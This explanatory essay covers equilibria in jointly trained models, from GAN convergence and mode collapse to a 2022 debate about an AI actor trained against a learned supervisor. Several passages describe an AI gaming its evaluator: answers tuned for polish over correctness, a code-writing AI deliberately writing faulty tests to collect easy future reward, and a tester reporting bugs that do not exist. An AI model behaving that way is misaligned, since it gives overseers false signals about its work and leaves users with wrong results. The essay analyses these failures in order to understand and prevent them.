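# Joint training of generators and discriminators, actors and supervisors, and the equilibria they can settle into

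## Joint training, equilibria and the dispute over how well they are understood

Joint training means training two or more machine-learning models in the same run, so that each one's learning signal depends on the current state of the other models. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples, typically images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's current samples from real data. The generator, in turn, learns from the discriminator's classifications. *Class12 GAN*, a set of lecture slides from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT, describes the discriminator as a learned loss function for the generator. A loss function measures how badly a model is doing during training, and an engineer would otherwise design it by hand.

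Unlike a hand-written loss function, a learned one changes during training, partly in response to the model it evaluates. The two models can therefore settle into an equilibrium where both do well on their own objectives but the outputs are still not what the designers wanted.

Suppose a company trains a model, the actor, to answer questions about tax rules. A second model, the supervisor, scores each answer, and the score is the actor's reward. Every week, human raters compare some pairs of the actor's latest answers, and the supervisor learns to predict which answer in each pair they preferred. The raters' preferences are the only outside signal, meaning the only information about which answers are good that comes from outside the two models. Each week the actor shifts towards answers the supervisor scores highly, which changes the answers the supervisor learns from next.

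This supervisor is a different thing from the critic in actor-critic reinforcement learning, though the names invite confusion. Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for what it does. In a video game the score supplies the rewards, and an actor-critic method adds a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present position. When a critic overrates a position, the points fail to arrive and the error shows up in its training. A supervisor has no such backstop. Its score is the reward, so an answer that it overrates simply earns more, and any correction has to come through the outside signal. (A single training run can contain both, with the supervisor giving the reward and a critic estimating it.)

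### A game with a good and a bad equilibrium

Game theory has terms for where such a pair might settle. In a simple version of the tax example, each player has two options. The actor can write careful answers, which get the rule right in plain prose, or showy ones, which are fluent, confident and mostly wrong. The supervisor can score answers by whether they get the rule right or by how polished they are. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the actor's first and the supervisor's second.

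| | Supervisor scores by the rule | Supervisor scores by polish |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor writes careful answers** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Actor writes showy answers** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The supervisor's objective is to predict which answer the raters prefer, so scoring by polish can serve it well, depending on the actor's answers. When the actor writes careful answers, two answers to the same question tend to differ in how well they handle the rule, and checking the rule predicts which one the raters prefer. When nearly every answer is wrong about the rule, checking it doesn't distinguish between them, and polish is the better predictor because the raters pick the better-written answer.

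A best response is the strategy that does best for one player while the other player's strategy is held fixed. If the supervisor scores by the rule, the actor's best response is to write careful answers, which yields 4 instead of 0. If the supervisor scores by polish, it is to write showy answers, which yields 2 instead of 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Careful answers scored by the rule form one equilibrium, and showy answers scored by polish form another. In the second, an actor that switched alone would drop from 2 to 1, and a supervisor would drop from 2 to 0. The second is an undesirable equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the players meet their own objectives but the outputs are not what the company intended. It can occur even though the players' interests never conflict in this game, since every cell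 gives both the same payoff.

Where the pair ends up depends on where it starts. Let the players mix their options and adjust the mix gradually. The actor gains from more careful answers whenever the supervisor scores by the rule more than a fifth of the time, and the supervisor gains from more rule-checking whenever more than two fifths of the answers are careful. A pair that starts above both thresholds moves to the good equilibrium, and a pair that starts below both moves to the bad one. (Exactly at the two thresholds lies a third equilibrium, but the slightest push dislodges the pair from it.)

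The outcome also depends on who moves first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first, knowing that the follower will play its best response. If the supervisor leads, committing to the rule brings careful answers and a payoff of 4, while committing to polish brings showy answers and a payoff of 2. It therefore commits to the rule and avoids the bad equilibrium. But this works only because the supervisor's payoff happens to track what the company wants. If the payoffs for showy answers scored by polish were 5 instead of 2, perhaps because polish is so easy to predict, the supervisor would commit to polish, even though careful answers scored by the rule would still be a Nash equilibrium.

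In a GAN, an engineer can update both networks at once, or can train the discriminator nearly to its best response before each generator step, which makes the generator something like a Stackelberg leader. *Thanksgiving Special 🦃* (2017), a blog post on ways of repairing GAN training, notes that the second, nested procedure behaves very differently from simultaneous updates. One can treat its outer loop as ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which a single network learns, but in practice only if the discriminator's best response is unique, or at least stable enough to give the generator a fixed target.

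### Bad equilibria, missed equilibria and stalls

When a jointly trained pair produces bad outputs, people tend to say that it collapsed. The word covers at least three situations, each of which needs a different repair.

The game itself may have only a bad equilibrium. Suppose the supervisor cannot check tax rules reliably, so its payoff from scoring by the rule is 0 even when the actor writes careful answers. Scoring by polish then gives it a higher payoff whatever the actor does. The actor's best response is to write showy answers, so the bad cell is the only equilibrium. Better optimisation would just get the pair there sooner. Changing the payoffs would help, for instance by using raters with the time and training to look up the rule and a supervisor able to learn from them.

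In other cases the good equilibrium exists but training doesn't reach it. In the original table, careful answers scored by polish are not an equilibrium, and where training goes from there depends only on the order of the updates. If the actor updates first, it switches to showy answers and the pair stays in the bad cell. If the supervisor updates first, it switches to the rule and the pair stays in the good cell. If both update at once, each responding to the other's previous choice, they move to showy answers scored by the rule, then back to careful answers scored by polish at the next update. They alternate between these two cells for as long as training runs, which is called non-convergence.

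Mathematicians can sometimes rule out the endless cycling. *Thanksgiving Special 🦃* reports a proof by Heusel and colleagues that a GAN converges to a local Nash equilibrium when its two networks learn at different speeds. At such an equilibrium, no small change to either network improves that network's position. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that the outputs will be good, because both the good and the bad cell of the table would satisfy a theorem of this form.

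Training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. This can happen when the actor produces only showy answers and the supervisor, scoring by the rule, rejects every one with complete confidence. All the rewards are zero, so the actor has no better answer to reinforce. The supervisor hardly learns either, because its verdicts are so extreme that small changes to its weights barely alter them. Both payoffs are 0, and either player could do better by switching, but the learning signal that would move them is gone. Training can also stop short of an equilibrium because the budget runs out.

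Training curves flatten both when training stalls and when it reaches a stable equilibrium. One way to tell the two apart is to freeze one model and retrain the other from several new starting points. If the retrained model scores better, the original pair was not at an equilibrium. Failure to find a better score is some evidence that the problem is in the game itself rather than the training, but not proof, because the search may have missed a better solution.

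Theoretical work often assumes that training reaches an equilibrium without stalling. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a GAN-like game with three players. Hugh always performs a task, Arthur knows nothing about the task and tries to pass for Hugh, and Eva tries to tell which of them produced which output, while Hugh tries to pass for Arthur. The analysis assumes that the game reaches an equilibrium at which one of the players is stuck. This assumption is reasonable enough for judging whether the game is well designed, but it leaves open whether a training run would ever reach that equilibrium.

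### The exchange of November 2022

In November 2022, a dispute arose over how well such games are understood, in the comments under *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They argued that the advantage of AI systems will lie in tasks with short horizons, whose results people can evaluate on their own merits, and much less in long-range strategy. One of their examples is an AI software developer that learns to write code by passing tests and, once deployed, also writes the tests for its own future code. The worry is that it might write a faulty test now, accepting a low reward, so that it can collect easy rewards later. Barak and Edelman thought this worry unfounded because training had rewarded each task separately and never the sum over tasks.

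That answer covers a system whose training is over. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that if training continues on measured outcomes, the model will learn to manipulate whatever produces the measurements. Boaz Barak replied that different AIs would propose features, write the code, review and test it, and evaluate the result, each with its own objective and its own large body of training data. The tester would learn to maximise the bugs it finds and the writer to minimise them. He wrote that if the systems trained jointly, as in a GAN, care would be needed to keep them from collapsing into "an undesirable equilibrium", but that this was "well understood".

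Christiano disagreed. He thought it unrealistic to train the systems separately and hope that they would work well as a team, since each would have to do its job in a world where other AIs did the other jobs. He also denied that the GAN experience carries over, writing that the dynamics of collapse would be "very different" and would depend on exactly how people divide the task and how well humans can evaluate one AI when another interrogates and tests it. He thought understanding was limited even for GANs, and would still want a lot more research on mode collapse (a generator producing only a few of the kinds of output present in the data) if a single instance meant that everyone died.

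I think the point about human evaluation matters most to Christiano. A tester that earns credit for finding serious problems has a reason to report problems that aren't there. The designers therefore add further systems to argue that the tests were misleading, and someone has to decide which side is right. Christiano compared that person to a layman arbitrating between two senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good today. In the table's terms, the layman is a supervisor who cannot reliably score by the rule, and with such a supervisor the good equilibrium may not exist.

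Barak then narrowed his claim, saying he had meant that people understand collapse to be a problem, not that they understand how to solve it. This narrower claim is easy to accept, since Fuge (2025), in *GAN Training Pitfalls*, gave the subject its own chapter in a course text as late as October 2025. Barak also restated the danger for a setting quite different from image generation. When a supervisor is learning a good metric for an actor's outputs while the actor is learning to do well on that metric, he wrote, there can be equilibria in which the two "jointly diverge" from what people would consider good outputs.

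Barak supported this with an argument about maximisation. Let M be the true quality of an output and M̂ a learned score that is close to M on ordinary outputs. The output with the highest M̂ may still have a low M. If M̂ is accurate to within a tenth of a point on 999 candidate answers but rates one worthless answer far above the rest, its average error is small, yet maximising M̂ selects the worthless answer. His example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human ratings. Optimising the learned score at first raises the human scores too, but with too much optimisation the two diverge, which is called overoptimisation.

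But this argument does not depend on joint training, because a frozen M̂ has the same weakness. Another commenter, who had worked on a study of overoptimisation, pointed out that the evidence did not come from joint training either. The study's reward model was trained only on samples from the original policy, the language model before optimisation. A GAN's discriminator keeps learning from new samples, so repeated retraining should reduce overoptimisation. The same commenter thought mode collapse in GANs was largely unrelated to the effect. The InstructGPT example therefore supports Barak's warning about learned metrics, but gives rather little support to the claim that an actor and a supervisor drift away together when both keep learning.

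The writer Gwern Branwen had a different objection and would accept neither "understood" nor "unsolved" without evidence that scaling up as far as BigGAN, a very large image generator, fails to cure mode collapse. Branwen also wanted someone to first refute the explanation given by Andrew Brock, one of BigGAN's makers, that generators drop modes because the small batch of examples in each training step lacks diversity. Another forum discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, includes a related suggestion that larger image collections may partly ease GAN instability. In a comment there, however, Branwen calls the discriminator's memorisation of its training data puzzling and doubts that anyone really understands why GANs work. Even a complete cure by scale would settle only part of the dispute. More images give a discriminator a better sample of a target that already exists, but Christiano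 worried about tasks where people cannot reliably say which output is good.

The two sides finished closer than they began. Christiano said he could accept a 75 per cent chance that none of this turns out to be a problem under current methods. He would disagree with 90 per cent but find it plausible, and he thought 99 per cent hard to defend. Barak doubted that 75 and 90 per cent differ meaningfully. By the end, he also advised against simply deploying a code writer and a tester in a zero-sum game over the number of bugs found, which is close to the arrangement he had started with. He preferred concrete, measurable goals for each system.

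The participants based their arguments on GANs, InstructGPT and, in a side dispute about robustness, programs that play Go. None of them had a worked example of an actor and a supervisor that learned together and went wrong together. Such examples are needed to answer the questions they raised. When such a pair produces bad outputs, has it reached a stable equilibrium, or has training missed a better one? Does a supervisor that keeps learning from the actor's newest outputs stop the actor from drifting, or does it drift too? Can larger models and more data fix the problem, or only delay it? And how much depends on the two factors Christiano named, the division of the task and people's ability to judge one model with another's help?

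## Generative adversarial networks: cycling, missing modes and equilibria that fall short of the data

GANs have an unusually reliable outside signal for a jointly trained pair, because the discriminator receives real data at every step and nobody has to judge whether an output is good. They have still failed in all the ways described so far. Some cycle, some stall, and some settle on outputs that cover only part of the data.

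### The 2014 game and its ideal equilibrium

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns a random input z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D gives each sample x a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the data. Both players act on a single quantity:

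V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real samples in the left-hand term and over generated samples in the right-hand term. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's lower it, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Now hold the generator fixed and look for the best discriminator. Write p_data(x) for how often x turns up in the data and p_g(x) for how often the generator produces it. A given x then contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) is largest at y = a/(a + b), so the best discriminator is

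D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If one kind of image makes up 6 per cent of the data but only 2 per cent of the generator's output, D* is 0.75 for those images, and the generator can lower V by producing more of them. Where the two shares are equal, D* is 1/2.

With D* substituted in, V depends only on the generator. It equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the data and the generator's output. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the generator reaches the minimum, −log 4, only by matching the data distribution exactly. At that point D* is 1/2 everywhere, and neither player can gain by changing.

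This result needs strong assumptions. Both networks must have unlimited capacity. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) derives D* by assuming that the value of D(x) can be chosen independently at every x, which no network with a finite number of weights allows. The proof that training converges also requires the discriminator to reach its optimum before each generator update, and it treats the update as a small change to the distribution p_g itself. The problem is convex in p_g, with a single minimum, but real training changes the generator's weights, and the problem is not convex in the weights.

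Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged the gap and pointed to the good results of neural networks in practice. In their experiments they took one discriminator step for each generator step, because optimising the discriminator fully would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. They also suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, a good discriminator rejects the generator's poor samples so confidently that log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly changes, which causes the stall described in the previous section. The alternative objective has the same equilibrium but gives the generator a much stronger signal.

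### The smallest GAN and why it circles

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) worked out what happens in a GAN with two adjustable numbers, the Dirac-GAN, when the discriminator does not reach its optimum at each step. All the real data sit at the point 0, and the generator always outputs one number, θ. The discriminator gives a sample x the score ψx, where ψ is its slope and a high score here means "generated". Real data always score 0, so in the linear form of the game the discriminator raises the product ψθ and the generator lowers it. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0.

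If both players update at once with learning rate η, the rules are

θ ← θ − ηψ and ψ ← ψ + ηθ

If training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the generated point lies to the right of the data, so the discriminator's slope rises and pushes the generator left. When θ reaches 0, where it ought to stay, the slope is at its steepest and carries the generator past. The generated point is now to the left of the data, so the slope falls until it becomes negative, and the process repeats in the other direction.

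Each step also moves the pair further from the equilibrium. The squares of the two new values add up to (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²), because the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 that is a factor of about 1.005, so a pair that starts at distance 1 is at about 1.64 after 100 steps, having gone round more than one and a half times. A smaller learning rate slows the outward spiral but never reverses it, and infinitely small steps give a perfect circle. If the players take turns updating, the pair stops spiralling outward but still cycles. Mescheder and colleagues found that alternating updates ran in stable loops around the equilibrium, with no sign of convergence.

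Eigenvalues can reveal this behaviour in larger systems. Near an equilibrium, we can write the direction of the next update as a matrix applied to the pair's current position (θ, ψ). An eigenvalue with a negative real part means that the pair moves inward, a positive real part that it moves outward, and a nonzero imaginary part that it turns. For the Dirac-GAN, θ moves by −ψ and ψ moves by θ, so the matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues solve λ² + 1 = 0, so they are ±i. Their real parts are zero, so the pair turns without moving inward. One simultaneous update multiplies the pair's distance from the equilibrium by |1 ± ηi| = √(1 + η²), the same growth factor as before.

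A gradient penalty supplies the missing pull. It charges the discriminator for having a steep slope, by subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from its objective, where γ sets the size of the charge. The discriminator's rule becomes ψ ← ψ + η(θ − γψ), the matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, −γ), and the eigenvalues solve λ² + γλ + 1 = 0:

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1)

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive γ. When γ < 2, the square root is imaginary and the pair spirals inward. When γ ≥ 2, the square root is real but smaller than γ/2, so both eigenvalues are negative and the pair converges without spiraling. With γ = 1, η = 0.1 and the same starting point as before, the distance to the equilibrium is less than 0.01 after 100 simultaneous steps.

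The penalty works by pushing the discriminator's slope to zero, which nothing else does even when the generator matches the data exactly. Image GANs can have the same problem. Photographs occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and a discriminator can score real images correctly while its score slopes steeply in directions that lead off the surface. That slope then pushes a good generator away from the data. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that ordinary GAN training converges near the equilibrium, but only for data spread through the whole space, so their proof does not cover photographs.

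Several other remedies do badly on this small example. The convergence proof by Heusel and colleagues, for networks that learn at different speeds, assumes that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes. The Dirac-GAN has no best discriminator unless θ = 0, because a steeper slope always scores better, and using two learning speeds did not help when Mescheder and colleagues tried it. The Wasserstein GAN, a variant that limits how steep the discriminator may be, also fails to converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. So does WGAN-GP, whose gradient penalty pulls the slope towards a value other than zero. However, Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well on real images, so failure on the Dirac-GAN is a reason for caution about a method but does not show that it will fail in practice.

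Mescheder and colleagues proved that, for GANs of any size, penalizing the discriminator's slope at either real images (R1) or generated ones (R2) gives local convergence, meaning that the pair converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The proof also requires small learning rates, a discriminator strong enough to detect any departure from the data, and a generator that can reproduce the data exactly. In experiments on the thousand object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, training quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but was stable with R1.

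### Missing modes

The Dirac-GAN has only one point to generate, so it can cycle but cannot drop part of the data. A larger generator might, because its best response to a frozen discriminator is to produce only the output with the highest D(x), however varied the data are. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator that trains too long between discriminator updates maps many random inputs to the same output. Discriminator updates are supposed to prevent this. Once the generator overproduces one kind of image, D* drops below 1/2 for that kind, and other kinds become more rewarding. Whether this works in practice depends on how closely the real discriminator's updates match D*.

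Li, Madry and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, tested this with data drawn from an equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width. Their generator is also such a mixture, and training adjusts only its two centres. The discriminator picks at most two intervals of the number line and labels everything inside them real. For distributions of this shape, the best two intervals reveal as much difference between real and generated data as any test could. Neither a lack of capacity nor a shortage of data can therefore cause a failure here.

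Li and colleagues compared two ways of training. The first computes the best intervals before each generator step. The second, which is how people train real GANs, moves the interval ends and the curve centres together by small gradient steps. They proved that with the best intervals, the generator reaches the true distribution from essentially any start with distinct centres. They also ran both methods from a grid of starting centres, with the true centres at −0.5 and 0.5, 120 random discriminators per grid point and 3,000 steps per run. The best-interval method failed only when the two centres began at the same place, because identical curves receive identical updates and can never separate.

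Gradient steps failed more often than they succeeded. In some runs the two curves swung wildly and then merged into one, a simple case of mode collapse. In others the learning signal faded and the centres stopped in the wrong place. Li and colleagues also tried unrolling, in which the generator's update accounts for the discriminator's next several steps. Unrolling five steps helped, but many runs still failed.

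The discriminator causes part of the problem. Suppose one of its intervals covers a region where generated samples outnumber real ones. The interval then lowers the discriminator's score, so gradient steps shrink it, possibly to zero width. It should move to a different part of the line, but a gradient step depends only on the slope at the current position. Once its width is zero, the interval never reopens and gives the generator no signal. Li and colleagues call this discriminator collapse. Extra discriminator steps don't fix it, because they can also shrink the interval to zero width.

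In this model, mode collapse is a failure to reach a good equilibrium that exists and that a better optimiser finds. This doesn't mean that the discriminator in a real GAN should be trained to its optimum. Nobody knows how to compute that optimum for neural networks, and it doesn't exist in the Dirac-GAN. Li and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Arjovsky and Bottou suggesting that an optimal discriminator can be the wrong choice in other settings.

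### Equilibria that accept too little variety

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that even if training works perfectly, the discriminator's limited size alone can allow the generator to leave out most of the data.

A generator that outputs only a finite set of images can pass every discriminator of a given size, however varied the data are. Suppose the set consists of m images drawn at random from the data. For any one discriminator, the average score over those images will be close to its average over all the data, just as a poll of a few thousand voters comes close to the whole electorate. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so if m is large enough, the averages will be close for all of them at once. Apart from logarithmic factors, m needs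 to be about p/ε², where ε is the largest advantage that any discriminator of that size can get.

Giving the discriminator more real images may make training steadier, but it cannot by itself close this loophole, because the discriminator's number of parameters sets the limit.

Arora and colleagues also proved that the outcome can be close to an equilibrium. If the generator has on the order of p² parameters, there is a generator and discriminator pair in which the generator fools every discriminator of size p, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything, and neither can gain more than a small amount by changing. The generator would do equally well by reproducing the full data, so the objective doesn't favour doing so. This is an undesirable equilibrium like the one in the tax example, here between two players with directly opposed interests and a perfect supply of real data.

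There is no direct way to count the different images a GAN can produce, so Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number with the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the odds are better than even that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. In general, duplicates become likely once a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of generated images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of s images contain a duplicate about half the time, the generator can effectively produce about s² different images.

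They trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, so its range was below about 160,000 faces, fewer than in the training set. At 640 faces, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90 per cent. ALI, a design that also learns to map images back to the random inputs behind them, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates at least half the time, which implies a range of about a million. That is about five times the size of the training set, but they point out that it is still far too few for human faces, since most people know several thousand others and find lookalikes only among twins.

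The figures were worse for some classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 6,000 images in each of ten classes. Arora and Zhang tested a Stacked GAN, then the best generator on that set. Duplicates became likely in batches of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, 100 for cats and trucks, and only 50 for cars and frogs. Squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of how many distinct images a generator can produce, which for cars is 2,500, less than half the number in the data. The repeated images did not closely match any training image, so the generators were producing new pictures rather than memorised ones, but with too little variety.

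The test has weaknesses, some of which the paper discusses. A generator that produced the same image a tenth of the time would yield duplicates quickly even if the rest of its output were very varied, though such repetition would itself be a fault. The automatic search may miss some duplicates, so the estimates should be treated as upper limits. The test does not work on blurry images, and its results on bedroom photographs were inconclusive, partly because 43 of 900 samples showed the same corrupted noise pattern.

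It is also unclear whether the theorem explains these low counts. For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images before the logarithmic factors. The theorem guarantees that a set of images that large would fool the discriminator, but it doesn't explain why DCGAN should stop below 160,000. Poor optimisation, as in the two-curve model, may well account for part of the shortfall. A rough experiment by Arora and Zhang provides better evidence for the theorem. They changed only the size of DCGAN's discriminator, and the generator's range grew almost in proportion before levelling off.

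Enlarging the discriminator can make it overfit the training images. Bai and colleagues (2018) argued in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that this is avoidable in principle. If a discriminator is designed to be good at distinguishing the data from what one particular family of generators can produce, a reasonable number of samples is enough to learn the distribution. This is useful for design if one knows the generator family well enough to match a discriminator to it.

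### Games with no Nash equilibrium to find

The proof of an approximate equilibrium assumed a generator much larger than its discriminator. When the generator is restricted and the discriminator is powerful, there may be no equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved this for data that follow a bell curve and a generator that can only produce narrower bell curves.

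A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the data have a spread of 2 and the generator produces a bell curve with any centre but a spread of at most 1. Even the most natural candidate for an equilibrium, the widest permitted curve centred on the data, is not one. It produces too few values far from the centre, so the best discriminator rates a value as more likely to be real the further out it lies. If that discriminator is held fixed, the generator does better by shifting its curve to the left or right. Farnia and Ozdaglar showed that every other candidate fails too, for the original GAN and, under suitable conditions, for Wasserstein GANs.

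When a generator cannot match the data, whether the game has a Nash equilibrium depends on how the generator falls short. If the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the best discriminator gives higher scores to values near the centre, so the generator no longer gains by shifting its output sideways. The Wasserstein versions of the game then have a Nash equilibrium.

Real image generators usually don't match the data fully, because their designers restrict them to keep training stable. Farnia and Ozdaglar ran the freezing test on three common GANs, each trained on handwritten digits and on faces. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for up to 10,000 more. In all six cases, the generator's objective improved quickly, but the pictures lost their quality completely.

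This is a clear example of overoptimisation in a GAN. A frozen discriminator is a fixed learned score, and the generator soon found outputs that scored well but looked terrible. Before the freeze, the same generator had trained against the same kind of discriminator for 200,000 steps and produced good pictures. The experiment therefore supports the commenter in the 2022 exchange who expected that a discriminator would limit overoptimisation if it kept learning. But in this task real data correct the discriminator at every step, and an actor's supervisor may not have that advantage.

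All six pairs in the experiment had been working, but none was at a Nash equilibrium. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* by measuring how each network's loss curves around the point where training settles. They trained two kinds of GAN on a simple artificial distribution, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Training settled at points that were stable for the pair but were not Nash equilibria. The generator's own loss formed a saddle there, rising in some directions and falling in others, so the generator could have lowered its loss by moving alone.

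Berard and colleagues give an example of how a generator and discriminator can stay at a point that is not a minimum of the generator's loss. The generator has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and the discriminator has one, φ. The resting point is θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and φ = 0. With φ held at 0, the generator's loss is (θ₂ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ − 1)², a saddle that slopes down as θ₁ moves away from 1 in either direction. But as θ₁ moves, the discriminator's update changes φ, which rotates the saddle until the direction that was downhill points uphill. They compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays in the middle if the saddle turns fast enough. Physicists trap charged particles by a similar method.

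Berard and colleagues concluded that reaching a local Nash equilibrium may matter less than people had assumed. That seems right for GANs, and it makes the freezing test less useful, since a pair that is not at a Nash equilibrium may still produce excellent outputs. Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a looser target, the proximal equilibrium, in which the generator's move is judged only after the discriminator has readjusted within a limited distance. As *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains, allowing no readjustment gives a Nash equilibrium, allowing unlimited readjustment gives a Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader, and proximal equilibria cover the range between them.

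### Does scale solve it?

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, partly answers Gwern Branwen's question of whether scale cures mode collapse. Existing GAN techniques were good enough to train large models on large batches of images, but the runs eventually broke down and had to be stopped early to keep a working model. Settings that were stable in small models became unstable in large ones.

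The BigGAN researchers looked for the cause of collapse in the network's weights. Most layers of the generator behaved well throughout, but in a few, typically including the first, the factor by which the layer can stretch its input grew during training and exploded when the run collapsed. Constraining these layers stopped the explosion, but no combination of constraints they tried prevented the collapse, so the growing weights were at most part of the cause. "Collapse" here means the breakdown of a whole run, not the loss of particular modes, so the BigGAN results leave Branwen's question about modes open. The results are clearer on instability, because scale improved GANs but also introduced a new failure.

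By 2025 large GANs had become much easier to train, in large part because of changes to the method. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) introduced R3GAN, whose training objective provably converges near an equilibrium. According to *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), this objective has the discriminator compare real and generated images in pairs and adds the R1 and R2 penalties from the Dirac-GAN study. Because training was stable, R3GAN could replace a set of tricks that earlier GANs relied on with modern network designs. It was competitive with the best models of its size.

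*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) scaled up GANs built from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A learning rate suited to a small model changes a large model's outputs more at each step, which in effect speeds up training and can destabilize the game between generator and discriminator. The learning rate was therefore adjusted to the size of the model. The best version reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.18 on 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet images after only 60 passes through the data, which the paper calls the best result for a model that generates an image in a single step. FID measures how far generated images differ from real ones in their average features and in how those features vary together, and lower is better. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) still described GANs as often having scaled less well than other image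 generators.

A low FID doesn't show that a generator covers the data. A model that only replayed 50,000 well-chosen photographs would have an excellent FID because FID, like the discriminator in Arora's argument, has limited power to distinguish a finite set of images from the full distribution. A test like the birthday test would be a better measure of variety, and the progress in FID since 2018 is no substitute for it.

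Adversarial training is also widely used in a narrower role, as a late stage in training diffusion models. Most leading image and video generators are now of this kind, and they are slow because they start from random noise and remove it over many steps. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes a line of recent work that uses a discriminator this way, either to sharpen a diffusion model or to train a fast copy of it that needs only one or a few steps. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025), for example, built a video generator that produces each frame in one step. It first adapted a diffusion model, then trained it to jump directly to its final output, and finished with adversarial training.

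The discriminator is useful in these projects, but engineers prepare carefully before using it. *AAD-1* (2026) lists training instability as one of two main obstacles to one-step video generation. If training starts from scratch, the first predictions are far from real video, and errors build up from frame to frame because the model learns from its own earlier output. *AAD-1* therefore starts with a different training method and adds the discriminator once the generator's output looks plausible. *SeedVR2* (2025), which restores damaged or low-quality video, calls large-scale adversarial training challenging but reports no mode collapse, and credits the low-quality input. This explanation is plausible because a generator that receives a blurred video of a street has to return that street, so it has far less freedom to drop kinds of output.

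*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (September 2026) continued training finished diffusion models with and without a GAN loss, from the same starting point, on the same data and for the same length of time, which isolates the discriminator's effect. For one model, PixelGen, the version with the GAN loss did better on the reported measures, though some of the gains were small. Training kept the original diffusion objective throughout and applied the GAN loss only where the noise was low enough for the model's current guess to look like an image.

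In most of this work the generator is already good when adversarial training begins, and often another objective or an informative input keeps its outputs close to the data. Based on the local convergence theorem, one would expect training to behave well under roughly these conditions, though the theorem doesn't strictly cover these models. Engineers had to arrange these conditions, and making the network bigger does not by itself create them.

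Cycling close to an equilibrium thus has a standard fix, and the small GAN shows why the fix works. But Mescheder and colleagues assumed that the generator can match the data and left the other case to future work. In that case, Farnia and Ozdaglar found games without a Nash equilibrium. There is also no general theory of how a run that starts far from a good solution gets near one, or of why the stable points that real GANs find, including saddles, tend to produce good pictures. Measures such as larger discriminators and informative inputs help with variety, but nothing guarantees that a generator that fools its discriminator has covered the data.

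## Networks that satisfy the discriminator by hiding information

A generator that fools its discriminator produces realistic images, but some tasks also require each image to match a particular input. A map made from an aerial photograph, for example, must show the same place as the photograph. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It learns to turn photographs into maps from a collection of each, with no record of which map belongs to which photograph. Because there is no correct map to compare each output with, CycleGAN uses a second generator to check the first. The two generators can learn to pass this check together without translating the photograph properly.

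### Two generators with a shared loss

CycleGAN trains four networks. The map generator F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and the photo generator G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Each has its own discriminator, which compares its outputs with real maps or real photographs. With only these losses, F could pair photographs and maps arbitrarily. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could shuffle the maps among the photographs at random and still match the distribution of real maps. They therefore added a reconstruction loss:

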